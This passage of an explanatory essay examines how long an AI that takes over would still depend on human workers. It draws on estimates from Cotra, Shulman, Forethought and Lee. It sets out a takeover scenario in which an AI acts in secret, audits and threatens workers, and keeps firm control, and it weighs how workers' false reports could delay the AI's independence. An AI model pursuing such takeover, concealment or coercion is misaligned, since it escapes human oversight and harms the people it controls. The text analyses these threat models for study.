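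An AI acting in secret could still have simple parts audited, because a laboratory can measure the hardness of a bracket without knowing what the bracket is for. It would have more trouble finding someone independent to examine a complete machine, because the examiner might recognise its purpose. It would therefore lose the audits of complex products, where false reports can go unnoticed for longest.

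Secrecy would also weaken the penalties for misreporting. An AI that was breaking the law could not easily sue a worker for fraud or call the police, and a worker it dismissed might tell someone why. It would therefore have to audit far more reports to keep workers honest. The AI could threaten workers instead, but that would give them another reason to report it.

An AI that no longer had to hide would escape these problems. In an article on self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Those systems could audit workers openly, but the workers would know that they were working for AIs.

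### How soon could robots replace the workers?

The longest-running disagreement is about how long an AI would need people. Shulman thinks that if carmakers converted their factories to make robots, robots could be doing more physical work than people within a year. Forethought expects robots to take over this work more gradually. The number of robots most recently took six years to double, but Forethought estimates that once AI can control them well, it might double in about a year at first, and then faster.

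Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AIs will be able to maintain and expand their own population without people. Lee gives this less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent. Much of their disagreement is about robot hardware. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are held back mainly by poor control software, which better AI would fix. Lee thinks the robots' hands are far less capable than human hands, and that they break down too often and cost too much to repair.

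Misreporting could lengthen this period without preventing its end. Forethought says that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when it wrote. If that number doubled every year, it would reach 100 million in about ten years. If spoiled parts and misleading logs stretched each doubling to 18 months, it would take about fifteen. The extra six months per doubling is an assumption, and the total delay would be shorter if doublings sped up, as Forethought expects.

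In a later article in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring dependence by how much output would fall if people stopped working. Today it would fall by 100 per cent in every major sector. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could first produce anything on their own, and "supremacy" for the point at which removing people would raise output. The loss from doing without people also limits what lying can achieve. Once that loss falls to 30 per cent, the AI would have a reason to replace workers whose false reports reduce output by more than that.

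Lee expects people to keep the last part of many jobs for a long time, because a cheap specialised robot with a human helper often makes more sense than a humanoid. The helper might carry parts to the robot and repair it when it breaks. He would then report on the robot itself, saying for example that he had replaced a worn motor in its elbow. If he had only cleaned the motor, the robot might pass its test and stop again a week later.
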